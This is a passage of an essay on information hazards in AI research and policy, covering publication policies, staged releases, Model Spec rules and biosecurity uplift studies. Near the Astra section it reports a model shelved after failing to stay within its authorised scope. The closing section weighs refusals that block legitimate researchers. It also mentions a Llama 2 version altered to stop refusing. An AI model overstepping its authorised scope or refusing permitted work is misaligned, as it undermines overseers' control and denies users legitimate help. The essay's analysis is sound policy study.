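Conjecture published the policy partly so that others would hold it to the rules and perhaps adopt similar ones. Several organisations were encouraging, but Conjecture later said that none had publicly committed to anything similar. Critics pointed out that Leahy had helped found a group that worked entirely in public, now ran one of the most secretive, and could change his mind again. Conjecture used the word "infohazard" throughout the policy and noted its two meanings, but did not name Bostrom.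 The policy is good evidence that the word influenced how an AI company organised its work, but weaker evidence that Bostrom's paper did.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

The hardest cases for such policies are findings that clearly help safety but might also advance capabilities. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what happens inside a trained model. If they succeed, developers might notice when a model is deceiving them. They might also learn why a model performs badly and build a better one.

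Interpretability research has helped capabilities at least once, on a small scale. Researchers at Anthropic had studied "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. H3 is an alternative to the usual design for language models. Its designers used a test based on the Anthropic work to find out what their kind of model did poorly, and built H3 to do it better. One new design is not much evidence that interpretability research often helps capabilities or changes how soon anyone builds dangerous AI.

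In April 2023, Soares argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability researchers should stop publishing if they learn enough to advance the most capable systems. He still supported the research and admitted that sharing less would slow it down. He suggested that people who promised not to use the results to build more powerful AI could share freely with each other.

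That month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that no single rule fits the whole field. They recommended publishing a finding widely if it had little potential to improve capabilities, and showing it to a few trusted people first if it had a lot. Both posts discuss the danger mainly in terms of capabilities and don't depend on Bostrom's classification.

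Hobbhahn and Chan's rule is sensible, but to follow it, researchers must predict uses that often become clear only years later. Soares had called such predictions very difficult in 2018. Researchers who take that difficulty seriously could end up withholding nearly everything. That would do serious harm in a young field, because newcomers learn it from published work and outsiders need that work to check whether a company understands its own models.

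### The staged release of GPT-2

A company that has already built a model has to decide whether to release the model itself as well as what to say about it. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but held back the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest over nine months:

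| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of all four versions |
| May | 355 million | A collection of text from all four, to help people detect machine-written text and study bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

The updated report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explained that the delay gave OpenAI time to learn from the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones, and gave the public time to become a little more suspicious of what they read. Meanwhile, four universities and research centres studied the larger models under legal agreements or through a secure connection.

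By November OpenAI had found little sign of misuse. It had watched public forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and saw some users discussing how to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. If OpenAI was right about the press coverage, the warning had created an attention hazard, though apparently not a serious one.

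Watching public forums reveals little about skilled groups that plan in private. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Even if misuse was rare, it is unclear whether that was because OpenAI released the model carefully or because GPT-2 was never good enough to be much use to criminals. The report noted that it was still difficult to produce convincing messages consistently without a person supervising the model.

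In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model similar to the largest GPT-2, partly to show that an attacker could do the same. By then, OpenAI's restriction had kept a comparable model from the public for about six months. It lasted that long partly because Leahy, then a student in Munich who had also replicated GPT-2, dropped his plan to publish his version after talking to other researchers.

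Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they were dangerous and should be open for that reason, because researchers needed access to build defences. Both arguments support openness, but they contradict each other about the risk.

Solaiman and colleagues used the term "misuse" for what they feared and "responsible publication" for what they wanted. They did not cite Bostrom. OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security.

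Staged release caught on to some extent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outsiders audit models during the process and that a neutral board choose who gets early access, since researchers might otherwise fear losing their access if they reported something embarrassing. Leaks can also disrupt a planned release. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through an online service in 2022, and someone leaked the full model 12 days later.

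### Why computer security may be a poor guide

The dispute over GPT-2 prompted Shevlane and Dafoe to warn about borrowing habits from computer security. OpenAI's critics used that field's familiar arguments that attackers will find a flaw anyway, that defenders need to know about it, and that secrecy is a poor substitute for fixing it. Gokaslan, for example, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people usually delay disclosing a software flaw for only about a month, so OpenAI's delay of several months was excessive.

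Many AI misuses exploit weaknesses that are harder to fix than flaws in software. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They relied on the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a useful ability that nobody wants to give up. Warning the public about fake text also has a drawback, since more suspicious readers may stop believing things that are true.

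Software that detects AI-generated text or speech could help, but it has limits. The developers of Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that if someone used their detector to discard the articles it recognised, the detector had more trouble with the rest. Detecting fake voices on the telephone might require a company to monitor everyone's calls, which would be expensive and cause many false alarms.

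Like Lewis in biosecurity, Shevlane and Dafoe warned against thinking only about the most capable attackers. Some defenders are also very capable. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers and would probably have discovered some methods before any attacker, in which case it would have learned little from their publication.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would make security worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. This supports more caution than OpenAI's critics wanted. But it is a general argument that doesn't measure the effects of any particular release, and it applies better to some uses of AI than to others. When a model finds flaws in software, for example, defenders can often fix them.

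Their argument mostly concerns attackers, whereas MIRI and Conjecture were worried about developers who mean no harm. An appendix extends it to careless users of a technology, citing Bostrom's 2011 paper for the point that many harms are accidents. Both men worked at a centre within the Future of Humanity Institute, and Gregory Lewis was among those they thanked. Their paper is one of the clearest routes by which Bostrom's reached the debate about publishing AI research, although it came after OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full.

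### Safety and competition in the GPT-4 report

By 2023 it was harder to tell why OpenAI was withholding information. Its GPT-4 technical report, published that March, gave test results but left out the model's size, its hardware, and how the company built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI attributed this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to be so open in its early years.

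Both motives can be real, and both lead a company to say less, but some omissions fit one better than the other. Anyone who fears that AI is developing too fast could plausibly see a new way to train much more capable models as a hazard. A general description of the training data would do less to speed up AI, but it might interest competitors and copyright owners.

Whom a company is willing to tell is also evidence of its motives. A firm worried mainly about misuse should be willing to share details in confidence with safety researchers who don't compete with it. OpenAI said it planned to give more information to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The plan was reasonable, but it let OpenAI, which stood to profit, choose the advisers and make the final decision.

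MIRI had no product to protect, so its motives in 2018 were easier to believe than OpenAI's. OpenAI referred to safety in general when it explained why it left details out of the GPT-4 report, but it did not use Bostrom's term or cite him. The idea of infohazards may not explain the omission, because an ordinary company might have left out the same details to stay ahead of its rivals.

### Limits on GPT-6 Astra

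On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions, Axios reported in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools". Two days later OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The company said in its announcement, "GPT-6 Astra", that it planned to expand access and loosen some of the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

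This is closer to managed access than to the staged release of GPT-2. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could keep it, whereas customers use Astra through online services, so OpenAI can still tighten the limits if tests for misuse or later experience show they are too loose. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument also partly supports giving selected defenders access first, because they can repair software before attackers get the same help. But defenders OpenAI doesn't select have to wait, and a small organisation may need the help as much as a large one.

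OpenAI presents these limits as safeguards for a dangerous capability rather than as an infohazard policy. The term "infohazard" has remained more common in decisions about research papers. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it decides case by case whether to publish, weighing the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI development, and that it has a "formal infohazard review procedure" for difficult cases.

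Bostrom's definition fits part of what OpenAI is trying to prevent, since Astra could tell someone how to break into a computer. It fits less well when the model can carry out the attack itself, because the user may not need to learn anything. Later that month, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The worry there was what the model might do on its own, which Bostrom had kept separate from the risk of spreading information.

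## Research on AI misuse, and rules for what AI models may say

Bostrom mostly wrote about people who know something and have to decide whether to tell others. By contrast, the staff of a company that runs a chatbot can't read each answer before it goes out, so they have to write a general rule, train the model to follow it, and apply it to millions of people they know almost nothing about. Between 2021 and 2024, two leading AI companies began using the term "information hazard" for answers that can do harm, but they applied it to different kinds of answers.

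### Private facts and weapons

The earlier use came mainly from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas, including "Information Hazards". This area covers models that leak private or sensitive information from their training data or correctly infer such information. For example, a chatbot might repeat a home address from a web page, or work out a person's illness from other things they have written.

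Weidinger and colleagues put helping someone write code for a weapon under "Malicious Uses". Bostrom's leading example, the genome of a lethal virus, would probably belong there too. Their use of "information hazard" is narrower than his but doesn't contradict it. They kept his condition that the information must be true, and put false answers in a separate area, "Misinformation Harms".

*The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many lists of AI risks into one database, used a later version of this list as a starting point, partly because it was among the most cited. The repository's finished classification calls the area "Privacy & security" instead, which is easier to understand and seems to lose nothing.

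OpenAI used the term in nearly the opposite way. Its *Model Spec* (2024) included the rule "Don't provide information hazards", which barred models from giving instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. A separate rule covered privacy. OpenAI therefore counted instructions for making a nerve agent as an information hazard but not a leaked phone number, while DeepMind's researchers counted the phone number but not the instructions. Anyone comparing how well two companies' models avoid "information hazards" first needs to check what each company counted.

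OpenAI's 2024 rule also barred models from encouraging or enabling self-harm. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for separate rules on self-harm and catastrophes, saying the catastrophe rule matters more and has to withstand much more determined attempts to get around it. One reader disputed that it matters more. Either way, there is a good reason to separate them, because advice on self-harm endangers the person asking, whom a kind reply may help, while instructions for a weapon endanger people outside the conversation. Forum users had invented "cognitohazard" and "exfohazard" to mark much the same difference.

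### How OpenAI's rule changed

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec partly for the people who create training data for its models. The first version made an exception for information that has reasonable uses other than weapons, or that is "generally easy to find online". A model should normally provide such information. For example, it should tell a user whether the American government regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, but refuse to explain how to grow a small sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger one.

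The exception resembles Lewis and colleagues' advice to ask how much a finding adds to what is already widely available. But a chatbot can add something even when every fact is public, by finding the facts, combining them and explaining them to a beginner. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer there is a stark difference between getting everything in one answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

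OpenAI had already accepted this argument for private information. Under the 2024 document, a model must not give out such information even if it is somewhere online. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz praised the same rule in the next version, because making information too easy to request can change the situation completely. That reasoning seems to apply to information about weapons as much as to a politician's home phone number.

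In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote the rule and dropped the exception for information that is easy to find. The new wording, which Mowshowitz quoted, forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. Weapons of mass destruction became one example among several. In another example, about methamphetamine, a model may describe the drug in general terms and explain its dangers, but may not give a precise recipe, even to someone who says the question is historical.

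| Request | Model Spec of May 2024 | Model Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps for making a biological weapon | Refuse as an information hazard | Refuse as an information hazard |
| A precise recipe for an illegal drug | Refuse under the rule on illegal activity | Refuse as an information hazard |
| Help with self-harm | Refuse under the same heading as information hazards | Refuse under a separate rule |
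| A politician's private phone number | Refuse under the privacy rule | Refuse under the privacy rule |
| Weapons information that is easy to find online | Normally answer | General facts only, with no exception for detailed steps |
| Translation of a dangerous text that the user supplies | Translate it | Translate it, but add or correct nothing dangerous |

OpenAI presented the February revision as a defence of intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) said that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, but that a model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. The new rule leaves more room to discuss each subject than the old one did, although it covers more subjects. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI was mostly willing to let its models discuss idea hazards and mainly wanted them to withhold the details.

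Lewis had doubted that anyone could separate the two so neatly, and OpenAI's rule partly allows for this. Under the rule, when information has both good and harmful uses, a model should also leave out "strategic insights" that could increase the danger. But this makes the rule much less precise, since almost any good explanation of why an attack failed contains a strategic insight.

By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) placed the rule at the "root" level, so neither customers nor OpenAI's own instructions within a conversation can override it. It also grouped information hazards with sensitive personal data as "restricted content". That category covers what DeepMind and OpenAI each meant by "information hazard", though OpenAI still uses the term only in its own sense.

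OpenAI made an exception for translating or summarising a user's own text because it thought this added little risk. It reasoned that someone who already has a text gains little from a translation, which many other tools could provide. The company had stopped accepting public availability as a reason to answer, but it still allowed an answer when the user already had the information. Whether the user has the information is easier to check than whether the public can find it, since the text is in the conversation.

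The rule seems to have changed little since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 that mostly concern teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, and mention no change to the rule on information hazards. The notes do record that in September 2025 OpenAI adopted "safe completion", in which a model tries to give whatever help is safe instead of simply refusing.

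Mowshowitz thought the test should be whether an answer makes the harm substantially easier than it would be if every AI system refused, not whether it contains actionable steps. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's rule for publishing, his test stops a company from excusing itself by pointing to a less careful rival. It also tracks the danger more closely, because a list of steps that everyone knows does little harm, while a single sentence could solve an attacker's last problem. But a model can't measure during a conversation how much easier an answer would make the harm, so someone has to study that beforehand.

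### Testing a model without writing a manual

Researchers who study AI misuse have to show what a model can do without producing a guide for attackers. Publishing the most dangerous questions with their correct answers would create such a guide, but if researchers publish only a warning that the model is dangerous, nobody can check it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem with *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for "weapons of mass destruction proxy". The questions cover subjects that are close to the most dangerous knowledge or that someone would have to learn first. The researchers assumed that a model that does well on them would probably also do well on questions about the dangerous knowledge itself, which they didn't want to print. They then removed sensitive material and released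 the rest publicly.

Publishing the questions let other researchers check them and use them to test their own methods for making models safer. Li, Pan and colleagues also described a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. It reduced scores on the biology and computer security questions almost to the level of guessing, while the models kept most of their general ability.

However, a high score on neighbouring subjects may not mean much. Companies usually want to know about uplift, the extra ability to do harm that someone gains from a model. A multiple-choice test measures what the model can answer, and a person who has the right answer may still contaminate the sample or be unable to work out why an experiment failed.

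The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to laboratory work, with 322 questions from dozens of virologists about problems that come up in experiments, many with pictures. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. Götting told Transformer that his team was shocked at first, because this kind of knowledge had seemed to require years of practice. He later suspected that people call it "tacit" partly because they can't hold so many separate facts in mind at once.

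The team published the scores and its methods but kept the full set of questions private. That protects against misuse, since the answers could help someone growing a dangerous virus as easily as someone developing a vaccine. It also keeps the questions out of the training data for new models, where they would make the test invalid. Many exam boards keep questions private only to keep their tests valid, so not all secrecy in misuse research is a response to an infohazard.

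Readers of the paper can therefore learn that a model beat the experts, but they can't easily judge whether the questions cover the problems that stop real attackers. This seems a reasonable compromise for one test, especially if independent specialists can see the questions on request. It would be less reasonable if governments had to rely entirely on tests that only the companies and a few contractors had read.

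### Leaving pathogens out of the training data

Weidinger and colleagues had pointed out that a model leaks private facts because those facts are in its training data, so developers can reduce the risk by removing them before training. Developers of biological models have since applied the same idea to data on viruses.

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Researchers can use it to predict the effects of mutations or to design new sequences. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) explained that they trained the model without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. They did this because anyone would be able to download the model, and they didn't want to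 make it easier to design such viruses. In their tests, the model performed poorly on these viruses, as intended.

Leaving out those viral genomes also makes Evo 2 less useful to people who study the viruses in order to stop them. The omission can't fully prevent misuse, because the genomes are still in public databases and other developers may include them in training. It mainly means that Evo 2 doesn't come with a ready-made ability to work with those viruses. That may still be worthwhile, because nobody can recall the model.

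David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, would go further with chatbots. He suggested to the publication Transformer that developers leave all microbiology of infectious diseases out of their models, which he thought would make them very hard to misuse. He accepted that the models would be worse for some research but suspected the trade-off was worthwhile. Doctors and medical students might disagree, because many ordinary questions about infections depend on the same microbiology.

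Proposals for tiered access aim to restrict the material without denying it to everyone. The 2026 paper on dual-use pathogen data, which proposed managed access for new datasets, also sorts pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to how much each kind would help someone train a dangerous model. The restrictions become stricter at each level, as with the biosafety levels that laboratories already use for live pathogens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that also works on biological threats, has recommended a similar system for the tools themselves, in which only verified users would have access to the riskier ones.

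The availability of tools doesn't currently follow any such scale. Transformer cites a finding by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, that dangerous biological design tools are just as likely to be open to everyone as harmless ones. If that is right, developers have mostly not taken the danger into account when deciding what to release, and they have not been too secretive about these tools.

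### The comparison missing from the 2023 studies

The case for these restrictions depends partly on how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon. In June 2023 Soice, Esvelt and colleagues published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, which describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them.

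That October, in another paper from Esvelt's circle, Gopal and colleagues examined whether releasing future models for download would give many people access to pandemic viruses. They invited participants to use two versions of Llama 2, a model anyone could download, to seek instructions for obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. The researchers judged that the other version, which had been altered to stop it refusing, gave some participants nearly all the main information they would have needed.

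Neither study included a comparison group with internet access but no chatbot. The genome of the 1918 virus and scientific papers on how researchers rebuilt the virus have been public for years, so the participants might have found much of the same material with a search engine. The studies showed that a chatbot would discuss the subject, but not how much it helped beyond an internet search.

The LessWrong user 1a3orn made this objection in *Propaganda or Science* in November 2023. 1a3orn checked the citations about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for limits on openly releasing the most capable AI models, and said that most of them led back to the classroom exercise. The best remaining evidence was statements by the AI company Anthropic about its own tests, but nobody outside Anthropic could see the data. 1a3orn also complained that Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all of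 the weak papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

The criticism of the experiments is convincing. The accusation about motives is harder to judge, because a funder that worries about a danger will naturally support people who worry about it too. Gopal and colleagues did refer to future models in their title, and their main point was that a developer can't rely on refusals once other people can alter the model. They could show that without an internet-only group, but they needed one to show that the altered model made the virus easier to obtain.

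Two studies published in January 2024 made the missing comparison between people working with and without a chatbot. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, teams planned imaginary attacks, and experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet gave slightly more accurate answers, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but the differences could have been due to chance.

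Both organisations published their results without publishing a usable plan, which weakens the claim that evidence about biological risk has to stay secret. Readers could learn how the two groups were chosen, what help they had and how far apart they scored without seeing what the participants wrote. The studies also undermined the argument of people who had cited the 2023 papers as proof of danger, so publishing a proper comparison could correct a mistake as well as support a warning.

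### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Making a working virus takes much more than a good written plan, so Hong and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. None of the tasks used a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025.

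Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Transformer reports that participants often named YouTube, rather than any chatbot, as their most helpful resource.

The two percentages make the result look more reassuring than it is. There were only nine successes in total, so different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the order of the groups. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and when Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

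Small gains could multiply, because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. If a model really made success at each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The trial found no sign of this in the completion rates, but it was too small to rule it out.

Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found very different results for work done at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two studies can both be right, because a novice may get much better answers from a model and still fail at the bench, where the answer is only part of the job.

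The obvious weakness of the laboratory trial is that it tested outdated models. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, companies had already released stronger ones. In December 2025, OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. No comparable trial of models from 2026 seems to have appeared, so the best public evidence describes systems more than a year old. Open laboratory trials are too slow to establish how dangerous the newest model is, so companies use faster tests that outsiders often can't inspect.

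Even so, the trial strongly suggests that important evidence about AI misuse can be published safely. Hong and colleagues could report their design, success rates and uncertainty because they used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. Some details should still stay private, such as a conversation in which a model solved an attacker's specific problem. But whether a model helps beginners more than a search engine does is an ordinary scientific question, and answering it doesn't require publishing instructions.

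Tests with a harmless stand-in virus can't fully show how hard an attack would be. A real pathogen may be harder to handle, and an attacker also has to avoid arrest and find a way to release the weapon. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so it is difficult to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

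Governments may know more about possible attackers, but they don't always tell the companies. Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model that it had a limited understanding of who might attack and what they could do, "partly because of information access restrictions". Expert 5 had made the same complaint to 80,000 Hours on behalf of companies that sell DNA. This secrecy makes it harder to decide what secrecy about models should cover. A government could brief a few people at each company with little risk, and this would probably lead to better safeguards.

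### Harmful answers and unnecessary refusals

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's rule on dangerous instructions had often failed. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report any of the cases to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

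OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding bad answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because they didn't want to block health researchers.

The report doesn't establish that any of the guides would have worked, or that they were better than what the users could have found themselves. The Decoder treats that as an open question. A guide simple enough for a high school student to follow may be dangerously clear, or it may leave out everything difficult. Still, these answers seem to break OpenAI's rule. The first Model Spec had an exception for information that was easy to find, which OpenAI might have used to defend some of them, but the company had removed it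 months earlier.

OpenAI had never promised that its models would follow every rule perfectly. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a target as well as a description, and says that training can't cover every situation and that a model rarely has full information about the user's circumstances. Publishing the rule was still useful, because reporters and employees could compare the models' answers with what the company said it wanted.

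The executives' worry about researchers deserves to be taken seriously, even if it was also good for business. Most people who ask detailed questions about pathogens have ordinary reasons. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine each year, and attacks by people with such training are extremely rare. A scientist working on a vaccine may need help with the kind of problem in the Virology Capabilities Test, and a refusal slows her work or leads her to use a less careful competitor's model.

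In tests by Google and Anthropic, biologists tried to get help from models with imaginary threats. Transformer reports that models generally speed up experts' work but tend to confuse novices, because the answers lack detail and go along with the user's bad ideas. This gives some support to the hope that models help researchers a great deal and attackers hardly at all, but most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about a skilled attacker than a beginner. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI would be much more likely to succeed than an untrained person. The people who lose most when a model refuses to help therefore have the same training as the attackers these experts fear most.

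No wording of the rule can fully solve this, because the vaccine scientist and the disgruntled virologist can type the same question. A model that refuses both will delay a great deal of useful research, while one that answers both will sometimes help the wrong person. OpenAI can reduce the conflict by checking who is asking, as it does for the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. A university laboratory could then get answers that an anonymous user couldn't. The checks would need to be quick and open to small institutions, or they would shut out some of the researchers the executives said they were trying to help.
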